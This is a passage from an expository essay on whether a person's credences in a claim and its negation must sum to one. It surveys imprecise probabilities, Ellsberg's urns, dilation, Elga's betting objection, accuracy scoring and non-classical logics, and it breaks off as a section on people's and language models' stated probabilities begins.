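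Keynes wrote, metaphorically, that weight measures the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence and probability measures the difference. This fits belief functions well. Suppose someone's evidence supports rain to degree 0.2 and no rain to degree 0.1. The sum, 0.3, indicates how much evidence they have, and the difference, 0.1, indicates which side it favours. Smets's method gives them betting probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. On this reading, Shafer's zeros for both life and no life around Sirius mean that we have no evidence at all. A Bayesian can agree with this and still have credences in life and no life that sum to one.

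It would be a mistake to lower both credences to reflect scarce evidence, and Lazic's treatment of gaps in the evidence avoids this. Suppose the evidence is 100 times as likely if the accused is guilty as if a rival story is true, but nobody has found the victim's body. Lazic suggests raising the 100 to a power between 0 and 1, with a smaller power for less complete evidence. A power of 1/2 reduces the ratio to 10. If the two stories were equally likely beforehand and no others are possible, credence in guilt falls from about 0.99 to 0.91, and credence in the rival story rises by the same amount. Both credences move back towards their starting value of 0.5 rather than towards zero.

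In the rodeo case, a court could reject the claim because the evidence has too little weight, without denying that the claim's probability is 0.501. The organisers could have issued tickets and did not, so they are responsible for the missing evidence. A court could require a minimum weight as well as a probability above one half, but it is hard to decide what the minimum should be. Keynes thought that we can compare weights only in some cases, such as when one body of evidence includes all of another and more, and he saw no clear principle for when to stop collecting evidence and act. He was not sure that his theory of weight had "much practical significance".

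## What becomes of the rule when a credence is a range?

A single credence does not show how much evidence it is based on, as Keynes's two urns illustrate. Many philosophers and statisticians therefore allow imprecise credences, which are ranges, narrow when the evidence is good and wide when it is poor. Two ranges cannot simply sum to one, but a form of the complement rule still holds for them.

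### A committee of credences

The usual model represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of just one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise credence in every claim and obeys the laws of probability. The person's lower value for a claim is the lowest credence any member has in it, and the upper value is the highest.

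Suppose the members' credences in rain run from 0.3 to 0.6. The member with 0.3 has credence 0.7 in no rain, and the member with 0.6 has credence 0.4, so the range for no rain is 0.4 to 0.7. Every member's two credences sum to one, but the lower values sum to 0.7 and the upper values to 1.3. The rule that survives links opposite ends of the two ranges:

lower value of ¬A = 1 − upper value of A.

The lower values for a claim and its negation sum to one minus the width of the range, and the upper values sum to one plus that width. If the range is 0.3 wide, the sums are 0.7 and 1.3. If the range shrinks to a point, the ordinary complement rule holds again. Shafer's belief and upper belief are related in the same way, and every belief function gives the lower values of some set of probability functions.

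The whole range for A determines the range for ¬A, but the lower value for A alone does not. If someone's credence in rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, their lower value for no rain is 0.4. If their credence in a home win is exactly 0.3, the lower value is the same as for rain, but their lower value for no home win is 0.7. The two lower values can also rise together. If a better forecast narrows the range for rain to between 0.4 and 0.5, the lower value for rain rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and the lower value for no rain rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

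The ranges leave out some of the information in the set of credence functions. For a coin of unknown bias, heads and tails might both have the range 0 to 1. These ranges alone would allow a credence of 0.9 in both, although no function in the set assigns those credences. The complement rule applies to each function, so we have to look at the set to see that the person obeys it.

### Buying prices and selling prices

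Peter Walley's 1991 theory, outlined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, explains the two values in terms of bets. The lower value of A is the highest price at which a person would buy a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. The upper value is the lowest price at which they would sell it. At prices in between, they may refuse to trade, be undecided, or never have thought about the matter. De Finetti assumed that anyone unwilling to buy at some price must be happy to sell at it, which makes the two prices equal. C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley built on his work.

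We can derive the surviving rule from these prices without mentioning a committee. Someone who sells a ticket on rain for $0.60 loses $0.40 if it rains and gains $0.60 if it does not. Someone who buys a ticket on no rain for $0.40 gets the same results, so a person whose lowest selling price for rain is $0.60 should have a highest buying price of $0.40 for no rain.

The gap between the prices also prevents the usual sure loss. Someone with ranges of 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 will pay at most $0.70 for the pair of tickets and sell it for no less than $1.30. Either trade gains them at least $0.30.

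Some ranges still lead to a sure loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, a person's credence in A lies between 0.73 and 0.80, and their credence in ¬A lies between 0.28 and 0.30. They will pay $73 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true, and $28 for one that pays $100 if A is false. They spend $101 and get back $100, so they lose $1 whether or not A is true. Even the lowest numbers in the two ranges sum to 1.01, so no pair sums to one.

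In general, at least one probability function must fit within all of a person's ranges. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) explains why this is enough to rule out a guaranteed loss. If a function fits, the person's betting prices are at least as cautious as those of someone who bets by that function. No set of bets can guarantee that bettor a loss, so none can guarantee the person a loss either.

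This requirement is weaker than the surviving rule. Suppose someone will buy a bet on rain at 0.3, sell it at 0.6, and pay at most 0.2 for a bet on no rain. They are safe from a sure loss, since credences of 0.5 and 0.5 fit their prices. But selling the bet on rain at 0.6 amounts to buying the bet on no rain at 0.4, which is more than they say they will pay. Walley's stricter condition, coherence, excludes this mismatch. Prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower and upper values of some set of probability functions. Different sets can give the same prices. For example, a committee of two members with credences of 0.3 and 0.6 has the same prices as a committee whose members' credences fill the whole range from 0.3 to 0.6.

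A gap in prices can also have causes other than imprecise belief. Wakker (2013), in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method*, describes someone who values a ticket that pays $1 million if A is true at $300,000, and a ticket on ¬A at the same amount. Their credence in A may still be exactly 0.5, since a cautious person may value an even chance of $1 million at only $300,000. Walley's theory avoids this problem by assuming that each extra dollar is worth the same. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, point out that if the other party knows whether A is true, the only safe prices for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true are $0 for buying and $1 for selling, whatever the person believes.

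### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg asked people to imagine two urns like Keynes's, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red from the first urn than from the second, and would also rather bet on black from the first.

If people prefer to bet on whatever they are more confident of, their credences in red and black are both lower for the unknown urn than for the known urn. Both credences are 0.5 for the known urn, so they must sum to less than one for the unknown urn. Black is the negation of red in each urn, so these credences violate the falling claim, and no rescaling can remove the violation.

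The Stanford Encyclopedia's main article uses Ellsberg's other example, an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. People often prefer a bet on red to one on blue, but also prefer a bet on "not red" to one on "not blue". If r, b and y are their credences in the three colours, the first preference requires r > b, and the second requires b + y > r + y, so b > r. No additive credences satisfy both. The table shows the range of possible probabilities for each bet.

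| The bet wins if the marble is | Possible probabilities | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Not blue | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Not red | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Someone who judges each bet by its lowest probability will choose red over blue, and "not red" over "not blue", as many people do. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a general version of this rule, choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. These choices depend on the decision rule as well as the set of probabilities. If one bet ranks above another only when every committee member agrees, red and blue are incomparable, and either choice is permissible.

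Schmeidler's alternative, also published in 1989, keeps one number for each claim but gives up additivity. We could give red and black 0.5 each in the known urn and 0.4 each in the unknown one, with 1 for "red or black" in both. Such numbers are called a capacity, and here they break the complement rule for the unknown urn. With these numbers, the ordinary expected value formula would value a guaranteed $100 on the unknown urn at only 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = $80. Schmeidler instead starts with the amount a person is sure to get, then adds each possible increase multiplied by the capacity of getting at least that much. A guaranteed $100 is then worth $100, and a bet on the unknown urn that pays $100 for red and $20 for black is worth 20 + 0.4 × 80 = $52.

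The lowest-value rule gives the same answer for a committee whose credences in red run from 0.4 to 0.6, because the member with the lowest credence values the bet at 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = $52. The two methods always agree if the capacity is convex and the committee contains every probability function that gives each event at least the value the capacity gives it. Wakker reports experimental evidence that people's judgments often violate convexity, so Schmeidler's method can describe some choices that the lowest-value rule cannot.

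Whether these choices are rational is less clear. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, pointed out that anyone who may choose the colour can toss a fair coin to decide between red and black. Their chance of winning is then one half, whatever the unknown urn contains, so they have no reason to pay extra for the known one. This reply fails if someone else picks the colour. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that people then suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage. A suspicious person can have precise credences that obey the complement rule and still avoid the unknown urn, because the offer is evidence about the urn's contents. Some experiments have also found that fewer people choose this way than researchers had thought.

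### How learning can widen both ranges

A committee can start with a precise credence and end up with a range. This is called dilation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example from the philosopher Roger White. White picks a claim X about which you know nothing, so your range for X is 0 to 1. He writes whichever of X and ¬X is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. He paints over the coin's original markings so you cannot tell which side is heads, then tosses it. It lands with X showing. You now know that it landed heads if and only if X is true.

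Every member of your committee starts with credence 1/2 in heads. Before the toss, a member with credence x in X has credence x/2 that X is true and the coin lands heads, and (1 − x)/2 that X is false and the coin lands tails. X shows only in these two cases, so the member has credence 1/2 that X will show. After seeing X, the member's credence in heads is therefore (x/2)/(1/2) = x, and their credence in tails is 1 − x. Since x takes every value from 0 to 1 across the committee, your ranges for heads and tails both become 0 to 1.

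So the lower values of a claim and its negation both fall from 0.5 to 0, and both upper values rise to 1. Within each member, credence in the claim and credence in its negation still change by opposite amounts, but this isn't true of the lower or the upper values. If ¬X had landed face up, the member's credence in heads would have become 1 − x, and the ranges would have been the same.

White thinks this shows something wrong with imprecise credences. You know in advance that your range for heads will be 0 to 1 whichever side lands face up, so it seems you should already have that range. The usual reply is that the two outcomes leave you in different states. A member with credence 0.9 in X moves to 0.9 in heads if the coin shows X and to 0.1 if it shows ¬X. These average 0.5, the member's original credence in heads, so no member violates White's principle. The two ranges match only because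 the committee includes members who lean toward X and members who lean toward ¬X.

The reply is convincing about consistency, but dilation can still make you willing to pay to avoid information. Suppose you follow the lowest-value rule and someone will sell you a $1 ticket on heads for $0.45, either before or after you look at the coin. Before you look, the ticket is worth $0.50 to you, so you expect to gain $0.05 by buying it. After you look, its lowest expected value is 0, so you will refuse it. You should therefore be willing to pay up to $0.05 not to look. For someone with precise credences, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* explores whether a different updating rule, or a ban on the belief states that lead to dilation, would avoid the problem.

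The range 0 to 1 causes another difficulty, called belief inertia. Suppose some evidence is twice as likely if A is true as if it is false. A member with credence x in A then moves to 2x/(1 + x). The members at 0 and 1 stay where they are, and the others still fill the space between them, so the range remains 0 to 1 however much evidence of this kind arrives. If the range had started at 0.1 to 0.9, it would have moved to about 0.18 to 0.95. Walley accepted that people in complete ignorance can't learn in this way and recommended starting from a range slightly narrower than 0 to 1. Belief inertia limits how well ranges solve Norton's problem, because although the set of all probability functions treats the ratio of water to wine and its inverse alike, anyone who starts with that set can't learn from such evidence.

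### Elga's two bets

The best-known objection to imprecise credences is in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), which begins with a case that seems to favour them. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident you should be that the next object will be toothpaste, and a range such as 0.1 to 0.8 seems more reasonable than any exact number.

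Suppose your range for rain is 0.1 to 0.8 and someone offers you two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. You know in advance that you will get both offers, your opinion about the weather will not change, and you care only about money. If you take both bets, you gain $5 whether or not it rains.

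Someone with a precise credence p in rain expects $(15 − 25p) from bet A and $(25p − 10) from bet B. These sum to $5, so this person expects to gain from at least one bet and will accept it. But across your committee, the expected value of bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. On Walley's account you may refuse both bets and so miss a certain gain of $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this.

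The bets work because of the same gap that protected you from a sure loss. Bet A is a $10 ticket that pays $25 if it does not rain, a price of 0.4, and bet B has the same price for rain. Your highest buying prices are only 0.2 and 0.1. Whenever a person's lower values for a claim and its negation sum to less than one, someone can offer both tickets at prices slightly above those values but still below one in total, and the person may turn down a sure gain.

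Elga argues that no decision rule gives an acceptable answer. One option is to bet by the midpoint of the range, which makes a $100 ticket on rain worth exactly $45. You will then accept at least one of the bets, but it seems odd that evidence that doesn't support an exact credence should support an exact price. Another is to let your choices narrow the range. If you refuse bet A, your range becomes 0.6 to 0.8, and you then accept bet B. But refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather, and on this view putting on a raincoat could make you confident that it will rain.

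A third option is to require people to plan ahead, or to judge whole sequences of choices. Elga replies by comparing a situation in which Sally refuses bet A and is then offered bet B with one in which she is offered only bet B. If she cares only about money, accepting or refusing bet B has the same results in both situations, so it is hard to see why refusing it should be irrational in one and not in the other.

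Elga (2012) later conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the lowest-value rule escapes the argument if people look ahead. Suppose you realise that if you accept bet A, you will also accept bet B, because the pair guarantees $5 and bet A alone might lose. If you refuse bet A, you will refuse bet B too and get nothing. The rule therefore tells you to accept both. Elga credits this point to Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. He adds that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as it did with White's coin.

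Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that refusing both bets need not be irrational and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of their reply, Elga's reasoning would also imply that no two goods could be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone who can't compare two careers with a third might also make a series of reasonable choices and end up with less than they could have had. This reply seems right for choices made one at a time without foresight. It is harder to accept for Elga's case, where the two offers come seconds apart and every member of your committee agrees that taking both beats taking neither. If you treat the offers as a single choice, refusing both is ruled out, so the defence depends on treating them separately.

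### How accurate is a range?

The accuracy argument for the complement rule also causes trouble for ranges, because it is hard to say how close a range is to the truth. Under the Brier score for a single claim, a credence of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false. Suppose the range 0.3 to 0.6 also gets the same penalty either way. If that penalty is above 0.25, a credence of 0.5 is sure to be more accurate than the range. If it is below 0.25, the range is sure to be more accurate, even for someone who knows that the chance is exactly one half. If it is 0.25, the two are equally accurate.

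The same three possibilities arise if the range has different penalties in the two cases. On a continuous score, either some precise credence does at least as well as the range in both cases, or the range does better than some precise credence in both. In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, Schoenfield (2017) concludes that people who base rationality on accuracy must reject the idea that evidence can require a range, and that even permitting ranges is problematic for them. One difficulty is that ties make the choice arbitrary. In *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield point out that standard accuracy-based approaches allow people to switch between precise and imprecise credences without new evidence.

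Defenders of ranges have responded by changing what the score measures. In *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, Konek (2023) treats a state of belief as a set of judgments about which bets are desirable. The score averages two kinds of error, judging a bad bet desirable and failing to judge a good one desirable. A cautious person makes fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second. For any coherent state, there should be some such score on which no rival state is sure to do better. This shows that ranges can be reasonable, but only relative to how much a person minds each kind of error.

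Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, study how to get people to report their ranges honestly. They trace the earlier impossibility results to indecision. A forecaster whose range for rain is 0.6 to 0.8 cannot compare two reports if some probabilities in the range give one report the better expected score and others favor the other report. If the person who will use the forecast explains how they will combine these expected scores, for example by averaging them or taking the worst case, the forecaster can choose. But the forecaster can then tailor the report to that method. Singh and colleagues therefore have the user disclose only the probability of each method and pick one at random for scoring. Under a suitable score of this kind, the forecaster does best by reporting the whole range.

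Schervish and colleagues keep the ordinary scores and ask which precise forecasts a person would find acceptable. Suppose a committee has two members, at 0.3 and 0.6. If a forecast is acceptable whenever some member thinks it best, the acceptable forecasts are exactly the members' own, 0.3 and 0.6. If a forecast is unacceptable only when every member prefers the same alternative forecast, every forecast from 0.3 to 0.6 is acceptable.

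The lowest-value rule allows only one forecast, which is 0.5 under the Brier score. The person's range for the negation is 0.4 to 0.7, so their forecast for the negation is also 0.5, and the two sum to one. Schervish and colleagues describe another strictly proper score, which treats true and false claims differently and makes the single forecast about 0.577. That number lies in both ranges, so if the two claims are scored separately, the forecasts sum to about 1.15. The rule therefore escapes Elga's argument, but its forecasts don't reveal the person's range, and their sum depends on the score.

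These methods are still some way from practical use. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026), on software that can answer with a set of labels instead of one, describes the closest work on scoring sets of probabilities as mainly theoretical. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses a different standard, calibration, which compares forecasts with how often the claims turn out true. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 claims the range 0.3 to 0.6, and between 30 and 60 of them are true. Someone who will receive $1 for each true claim can use the range to predict correctly that they will collect between $30 and $60. Between 40 and 70 of the claims must be false, so the range for the negations, 0.4 to 0.7, is calibrated too. But a forecaster who gives every claim the range 0 to 1 is always calibrated and provides no useful information,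 so calibration cannot be the only standard.

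## Does the rule hold if a claim can be neither true nor false?

The arguments for the complement rule all assume that exactly one of A and ¬A is true. Additivity gives a total of one only because "A or ¬A" is certain. Cox's derivation assumes that negating a claim twice gives back the same claim. The sure-loss argument needs exactly one of the two tickets to pay, and the accuracy argument allows only two cases, one in which A is true and one in which ¬A is true. These assumptions belong to classical logic. Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński (2022) point out in *Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books* that formal epistemologists usually rely on classical logic without saying so.

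Some sentences seem to be neither true nor false. Suppose a man is 178 cm tall, and neither "tall" nor "not tall" clearly applies to him. Many people feel that the question of whether he is tall then has no correct answer, even if we know his exact height. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true," raises a different problem. If it is true, then it is not true, because that is what it says. If it is not true, then what it says is correct, so it is true. Some philosophers conclude that the liar sentence is neither true nor false, and others, such as Graham Priest, that both it and its negation are true.

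If propositions are sets of possibilities, as on the received view, the rule can have no exceptions for claims that are neither true nor false. Anyone who exempts borderline cases from the rule must therefore attach credences to something other than sets of possibilities. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, mostly attaches them to sentences.

### Rejecting both a claim and its negation

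Hartry Field thinks it is misguided even to speculate about whether a man of borderline height is tall. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), he proposes that we can reject both "He is tall" and "He is not tall", giving each a credence near zero.

In Field's model, there are three possibilities: it is a determinate fact that A, it is a determinate fact that ¬A, or neither. Give them probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₀, which sum to one. Credence in A is q₁ and credence in ¬A is q₂, so

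cr(A) + cr(¬A) = 1 − q₀.

If we see a man from far away, we might have credence 0.3 that he is clearly tall, 0.2 that he is clearly not, and 0.5 that he is borderline. On Field's theory, our credences in "tall" and "not tall" then sum to 0.5. If we learn that his height is 178 cm and are sure that this is borderline, both credences fall to zero. If we instead learn that he is either a basketball player or a jockey, and are sure that he is not borderline, they sum to one. The complement rule is therefore a special case of Field's theory, which holds when we are sure that the claim is not borderline.

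In this paper, Field keeps classical logic but gives up additivity, since "He is tall or he is not tall" has credence 1 even when each half has credence 0. Field suggests that this combination seems odd because we assume classical logic requires classical probability. Field later abandoned classical logic, arguing in *No fact of the matter* that we need to reject the law of excluded middle, the principle that "A or ¬A" always holds.

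Field's credences satisfy Shafer's conditions for belief functions, but credences in a claim and its negation can sum to less than one for a different reason. Shafer assigns low belief both to there being life around Sirius and to there being none, because we lack evidence. Field doesn't think ignorance alone justifies a sum below one. Someone who is sure that there is a fact of the matter about life around Sirius should have credences that sum to one, if they have precise credences.

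Field also holds that to regard a question as having no determinate answer is to have credences in the claim and its negation that sum to less than one. This explanation works only if nothing else lowers the sum, and followers of Shafer think that ignorance lowers it too. Field considers a similar worry about imprecise credences, whose lower values also sum to less than one, and replies that the lower values alone do not fully represent what a person believes.

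Williams (2014) shows in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* that rejecting both sides creates a problem outside vagueness. Some philosophers hold that claims about an open future are not yet true or false. If we had to reject every such claim, we could not have any confidence that a spinning coin will land heads, or any confidence that it will not. Hardly anyone would accept this. A defender of Field's view can say that the open future is a different kind of indeterminacy, or that there is a fact about how the coin will land.

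### When a claim must be established to be true

Intuitionistic logic provides a different reason to give up the rule. On one reading of this logic, a claim holds only once we have established it, and its negation holds only once we have established that nobody could ever establish it. For some claims we have done neither, so "A or ¬A" is not a law. A implies ¬¬A, but the converse fails, because showing that nobody can refute a claim is not the same as establishing it.

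Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, generalises the laws of probability so that they can be combined with any logic. Contradictions get 0 and logical truths get 1, a claim never gets more than something it implies, and the credences in A and B sum to the credences in "A or B" and "A and B". "A and ¬A" is still a contradiction in intuitionistic logic, so

cr(A) + cr(¬A) = cr(A or ¬A).

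The right-hand side is 1 in classical logic, but it can be any value from 0 to 1 in intuitionistic logic. The table adapts a diagram of Weatherson's to show someone's credences about which stage an inquiry has reached.

| Stage | Credence | What holds at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing settled | 0.2 | None of A, ¬A and ¬¬A |
| A ruled out | 0.3 | ¬A |
| Refutation of A ruled out, but A not established | 0.1 | ¬¬A |
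| A established | 0.4 | A and ¬¬A |

If credence in A is 0.4, credence in ¬A is 0.3 and credence in ¬¬A is 0.5, then negating A twice changes the credence from 0.4 to 0.5, so Cox's equation S(S(x)) = x fails.

An intuitionist who wants to avoid the complement rule must do more than deny that A and ¬¬A always have the same credence. Intuitionistic logic treats ¬¬¬A as equivalent to ¬A. Suppose every value from 0 to 1 can occur as a credence, and a single continuous function S, falling from 1 to 0, gives the credence in a claim's negation. Then S(S(S(x))) = S(x) for every x. Every credence y is S(x) for some x, so S(S(y)) = y, and A and ¬¬A would always have the same credence. The intuitionist must therefore also deny that such a function exists, most naturally by denying that credence in A fixes credence in ¬A.

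Weatherson recommends this approach to people who, like Shafer, want low credence in both a claim and its negation when there is little evidence. They can change the logic instead of giving up additivity. This also gives them one reply to all the standard arguments for the complement rule, since each uses classical reasoning.

Weatherson's version of the betting argument assumes that a ticket on A pays only when somebody finds out that A is true. Suppose we can bet on whether a suspect committed a famous murder. We may never find out, so it can be reasonable to pay less than half the prize for a ticket on each side. Selling both tickets at these prices does not guarantee a loss, because neither may ever pay.

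But these prices seem to reflect doubt about whether we will be paid, not low credence in both guilt and innocence. As with the spy's message, "We will find out that the suspect did it" and "We will find out that the suspect did not do it" are not negations of each other, so both can be improbable. The prices give credences in guilt and innocence only if a claim's truth consists in our finding it out. That is hard to believe about a murder but more plausible in mathematics, where some people think that truth consists in having a proof. Weatherson grants that many readers will count such views against the theory, and aims the argument at people who already lean towards them.

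### What the two losses show without classical logic

Williams (2012), in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics*, generalises Joyce's accuracy argument so that it no longer assumes classical logic. For each way a claim can turn out, Williams uses the credence that an all-knowing person would have. This is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, but if it is neither, the number depends on the non-classical theory adopted. Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, had already extended the sure-loss argument to several non-classical logics.

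The betting and accuracy arguments agree if a ticket on a claim pays the same number that the accuracy argument assigns to that claim. A set of credences then avoids loss under both arguments if it is a weighted average of the possible outcomes, with weights that sum to one. In the classical case, these averages form the line segment x + y = 1 from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where x is the credence in the claim and y is the credence in its negation.

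If A and ¬A can both fail to be true, and an all-knowing person would then reject both, (0, 0) becomes a third corner. The coherent pairs fill the triangle between the three corners, where x + y ≤ 1. For example, credences of 0.3 in A and 0.4 in ¬A are the average of the corners with weight 0.3 on A, 0.4 on ¬A and 0.3 on neither.

If a claim and its negation can both fail to be true, one half of the sure-loss argument fails. Someone who sells tickets on the two at 0.3 and 0.4 receives 0.70 and has to pay out 1 if either is true. If neither is true, they pay out nothing and keep the 0.70, so the loss is no longer certain. The other half still works, because anyone who pays more than 1 for the pair gets back at most 1.

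The accuracy argument changes in the same way. Under the Brier score, credences of 0.2 and 0.1 in a claim and its negation are sure to do worse than 0.55 and 0.45 if the claim must be true or false, but not if it can be neither.

| Credences in A and ¬A | Score if A is true | Score if ¬A is true | Score if neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 | 0.505 |

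Lower scores are better, so the first pair does much better if neither claim is true. But 0.6 in both is still sure to do worse than 0.5 in both, because in this third case 0.6 in both scores 0.72 and 0.5 in both scores 0.50.

If we follow Priest and allow both the liar sentence and its negation to be true, the third corner is (1, 1) instead. The coherent pairs then satisfy x + y ≥ 1, and someone certain that both are true has credences that sum to 2. Someone whose credences sum to less than 1 now faces a sure loss, since they sell both tickets for less than 1 in total and have to pay out at least 1. Someone who allows for both kinds of exception has all four corners, so no pair of credences between 0 and 1 is incoherent.

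These arguments therefore can't show whether classical logic has exceptions. They show which credences are coherent once we have settled what can happen and what an all-knowing person would believe in each case. Some theories leave open what that person would believe. Tim Maudlin, for example, holds that sentences like the liar have a third status, which gives no guidance for belief.

### Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

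Some theories of vagueness use degrees of truth, as fuzzy logic does. "He is tall" might be true to degree 0.5 of a man of 178 cm and to degree 0.8 of a man of 184 cm. If A is true to degree v, its negation is usually said to be true to degree 1 − v. The degrees for a claim and its negation, such as 0.8 and 0.2, therefore sum to 1. Averages of these pairs do too, so the complement rule holds again. Milne (2009), in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, derives the rule from bets that pay a fraction of the prize equal to the degree of truth.

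The rule can hold without classical logic if truth comes in degrees. In a common system of this kind, "A or B" has the higher of the two claims' degrees of truth and "A and B" has the lower. If "He is tall" is true to degree 0.5, so are "He is not tall", "He is tall or not tall" and "He is tall and not tall". Someone who knows this has credence 0.5 in all four claims. Their credences in "He is tall" and "He is not tall" sum to one, even though they are only half confident in this instance of the law of excluded middle.

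A degree of truth, such as how well "tall" fits a man, doesn't depend on what anyone knows, so it differs from a degree of belief, which is a person's confidence. An all-knowing person would have credence 0 or 1 that a coin landed heads but, on this theory, credence 0.5 that a man of 178 cm is tall. Other people's credence is the average of the possible degrees of truth, weighted by how probable they think each degree is. Someone who thinks it equally likely that a man is tall to degree 1 and to degree 0.4 has credence 0.7 that he is tall.

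One number can therefore stand for different states of mind. We can have credence 0.5 that a man is tall because we think he is equally likely to be a basketball player or a jockey, or because we can see that he is half-tall. Gil Sanchez and colleagues propose a separate credence for each truth value. If we have credence 0.25 that a claim is true and 1/6 that it is half-true, a fair price for a ticket on it is 0.25 + (1/2 × 1/6) = 1/3 of the prize. They doubt that sure-loss arguments outside classical logic show irrationality unless we explain in this way why a price is fair.

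Whether the prices sum to one also depends on what happens to a bet in the borderline case. Dietz's *On Generalizing Kolmogorov* (2010) compares the first three options in the table. The numbers are for someone with credence 0.3 that a man is clearly tall, 0.4 that he is clearly not, and 0.3 that he is borderline.

| If the man is borderline, each ticket | Price for "tall" | Price for "not tall" | Total |
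|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the price paid | 3/7 | 4/7 | 1 |
| Pays half the prize | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Pays nothing | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pays the whole prize | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The third option is the most attractive for the logic that Dietz considers, because only it ensures that nobody is more confident of a claim than of something it implies. We cannot base the choice on betting custom, since a bookmaker could adopt any of these rules.

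Williams illustrates a difficulty for half-confidence with two colour patches on the border between red and orange, whose shades differ too slightly for anyone to see. If each is red to degree 0.5, "The first is red and the second is not" is also true to degree 0.5. We should then be half confident that red ends between the two patches, but most people would reject this outright. Field's theory gives the better answer here, since under it someone sure that both patches are borderline has credence 0 in the conjunction.

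### Replies on behalf of the rule

One reply limits the complement rule to claims with no borderline cases, where Field's theory agrees with it. This gives up little if such claims are common, but almost every ordinary claim has some borderline cases. For example, it is unclear whether "It will rain tomorrow" is true if only a few drops fall on one street. On Field's view, someone with credence 0.7 in clear rain and 0.02 in a borderline case would have credence 0.7 in rain and 0.28 in no rain. These sum to 0.98, so the rule is a good approximation but not an exact law.

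We can also replace a vague claim with a precise one, such as "He is over 180 cm tall" or "The gauge will record at least 1 mm of rain", as a bookmaker would before taking bets. Credences in the precise claim and its negation should sum to one. The replacement is sensible in practice, but it leaves open how confident we should be in the original claim.

A third reply treats vagueness as ignorance. Timothy Williamson holds that there is a precise height at which "tall" begins to apply, though we cannot know what it is. Someone who thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the line is at or below 178 cm should then have credence 0.4 that a man of exactly that height is tall, and 0.6 that he is not. Williamson argues that there must be a fact about whether the man is tall, because either he is or he is not, and whichever is the case is a fact.

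Field accepts the first step but denies that "He is tall" implies "It is a determinate fact that he is tall". Field also objects that Williamson's view blurs the difference between questions we cannot answer and questions that have no answer. We may never learn some details of the inside of a black hole, but we can still believe there are facts about them. It is much harder to believe in a hidden fact about whether 178 cm is tall, since nothing in how people use the word seems to pick out an exact height. But Williamson's view lets us keep both classical logic and the complement rule for every vague claim.

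None of these replies helps with the liar sentence, which has no borderline cases and no obvious precise replacement. A defender of the rule can say that the sentence expresses no proposition, so there is nothing to have a credence in. But they still have to explain why we seem to understand it well enough to derive a contradiction from it.

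## Do the probabilities that people and language models state obey the rule?

Experiments on stated probabilities show how people and machines reason, not how they should, so a defender of the complement rule can treat every violation as a mistake. But critics of the rule often rely on what seems natural, as Smets did with the cough, and experiments can test when people become more confident of a claim without becoming less confident of its negation. Experiments can also test whether a stated percentage reports a belief the person already had or one the question produced.

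### Two options and more than two

When exactly one of two options must be true, the probabilities that people state for them usually total about one. With three or more options, the total is usually higher. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a theory that covers both cases in *Support Theory* (1994). On this theory, people judge how strongly their evidence supports an option and how strongly it supports the alternative. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for the alternative, the probability they state for A is

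s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The probability of B has the same denominator, so the two sum to one.

Totals above one arise because people lump several alternatives together and overlook some of the evidence for them. Suppose someone's support is 4 for a home win, 2 for a draw and 4 for an away win. When they consider a home win, the alternative is "no home win". Its support would be 6 if they considered the draw and the away win separately, but it may be only 4 if they lump the two together. They would then give a home win a probability of 4/8, or 0.5, and likewise an away win. If their support for "no draw" is 6 instead of 8, they give a draw 2/8, or 0.25. The three probabilities total 1.25, although the probabilities of each result and its negation still sum to one. Support theory therefore describes people who obey the complement rule but violate additivity.

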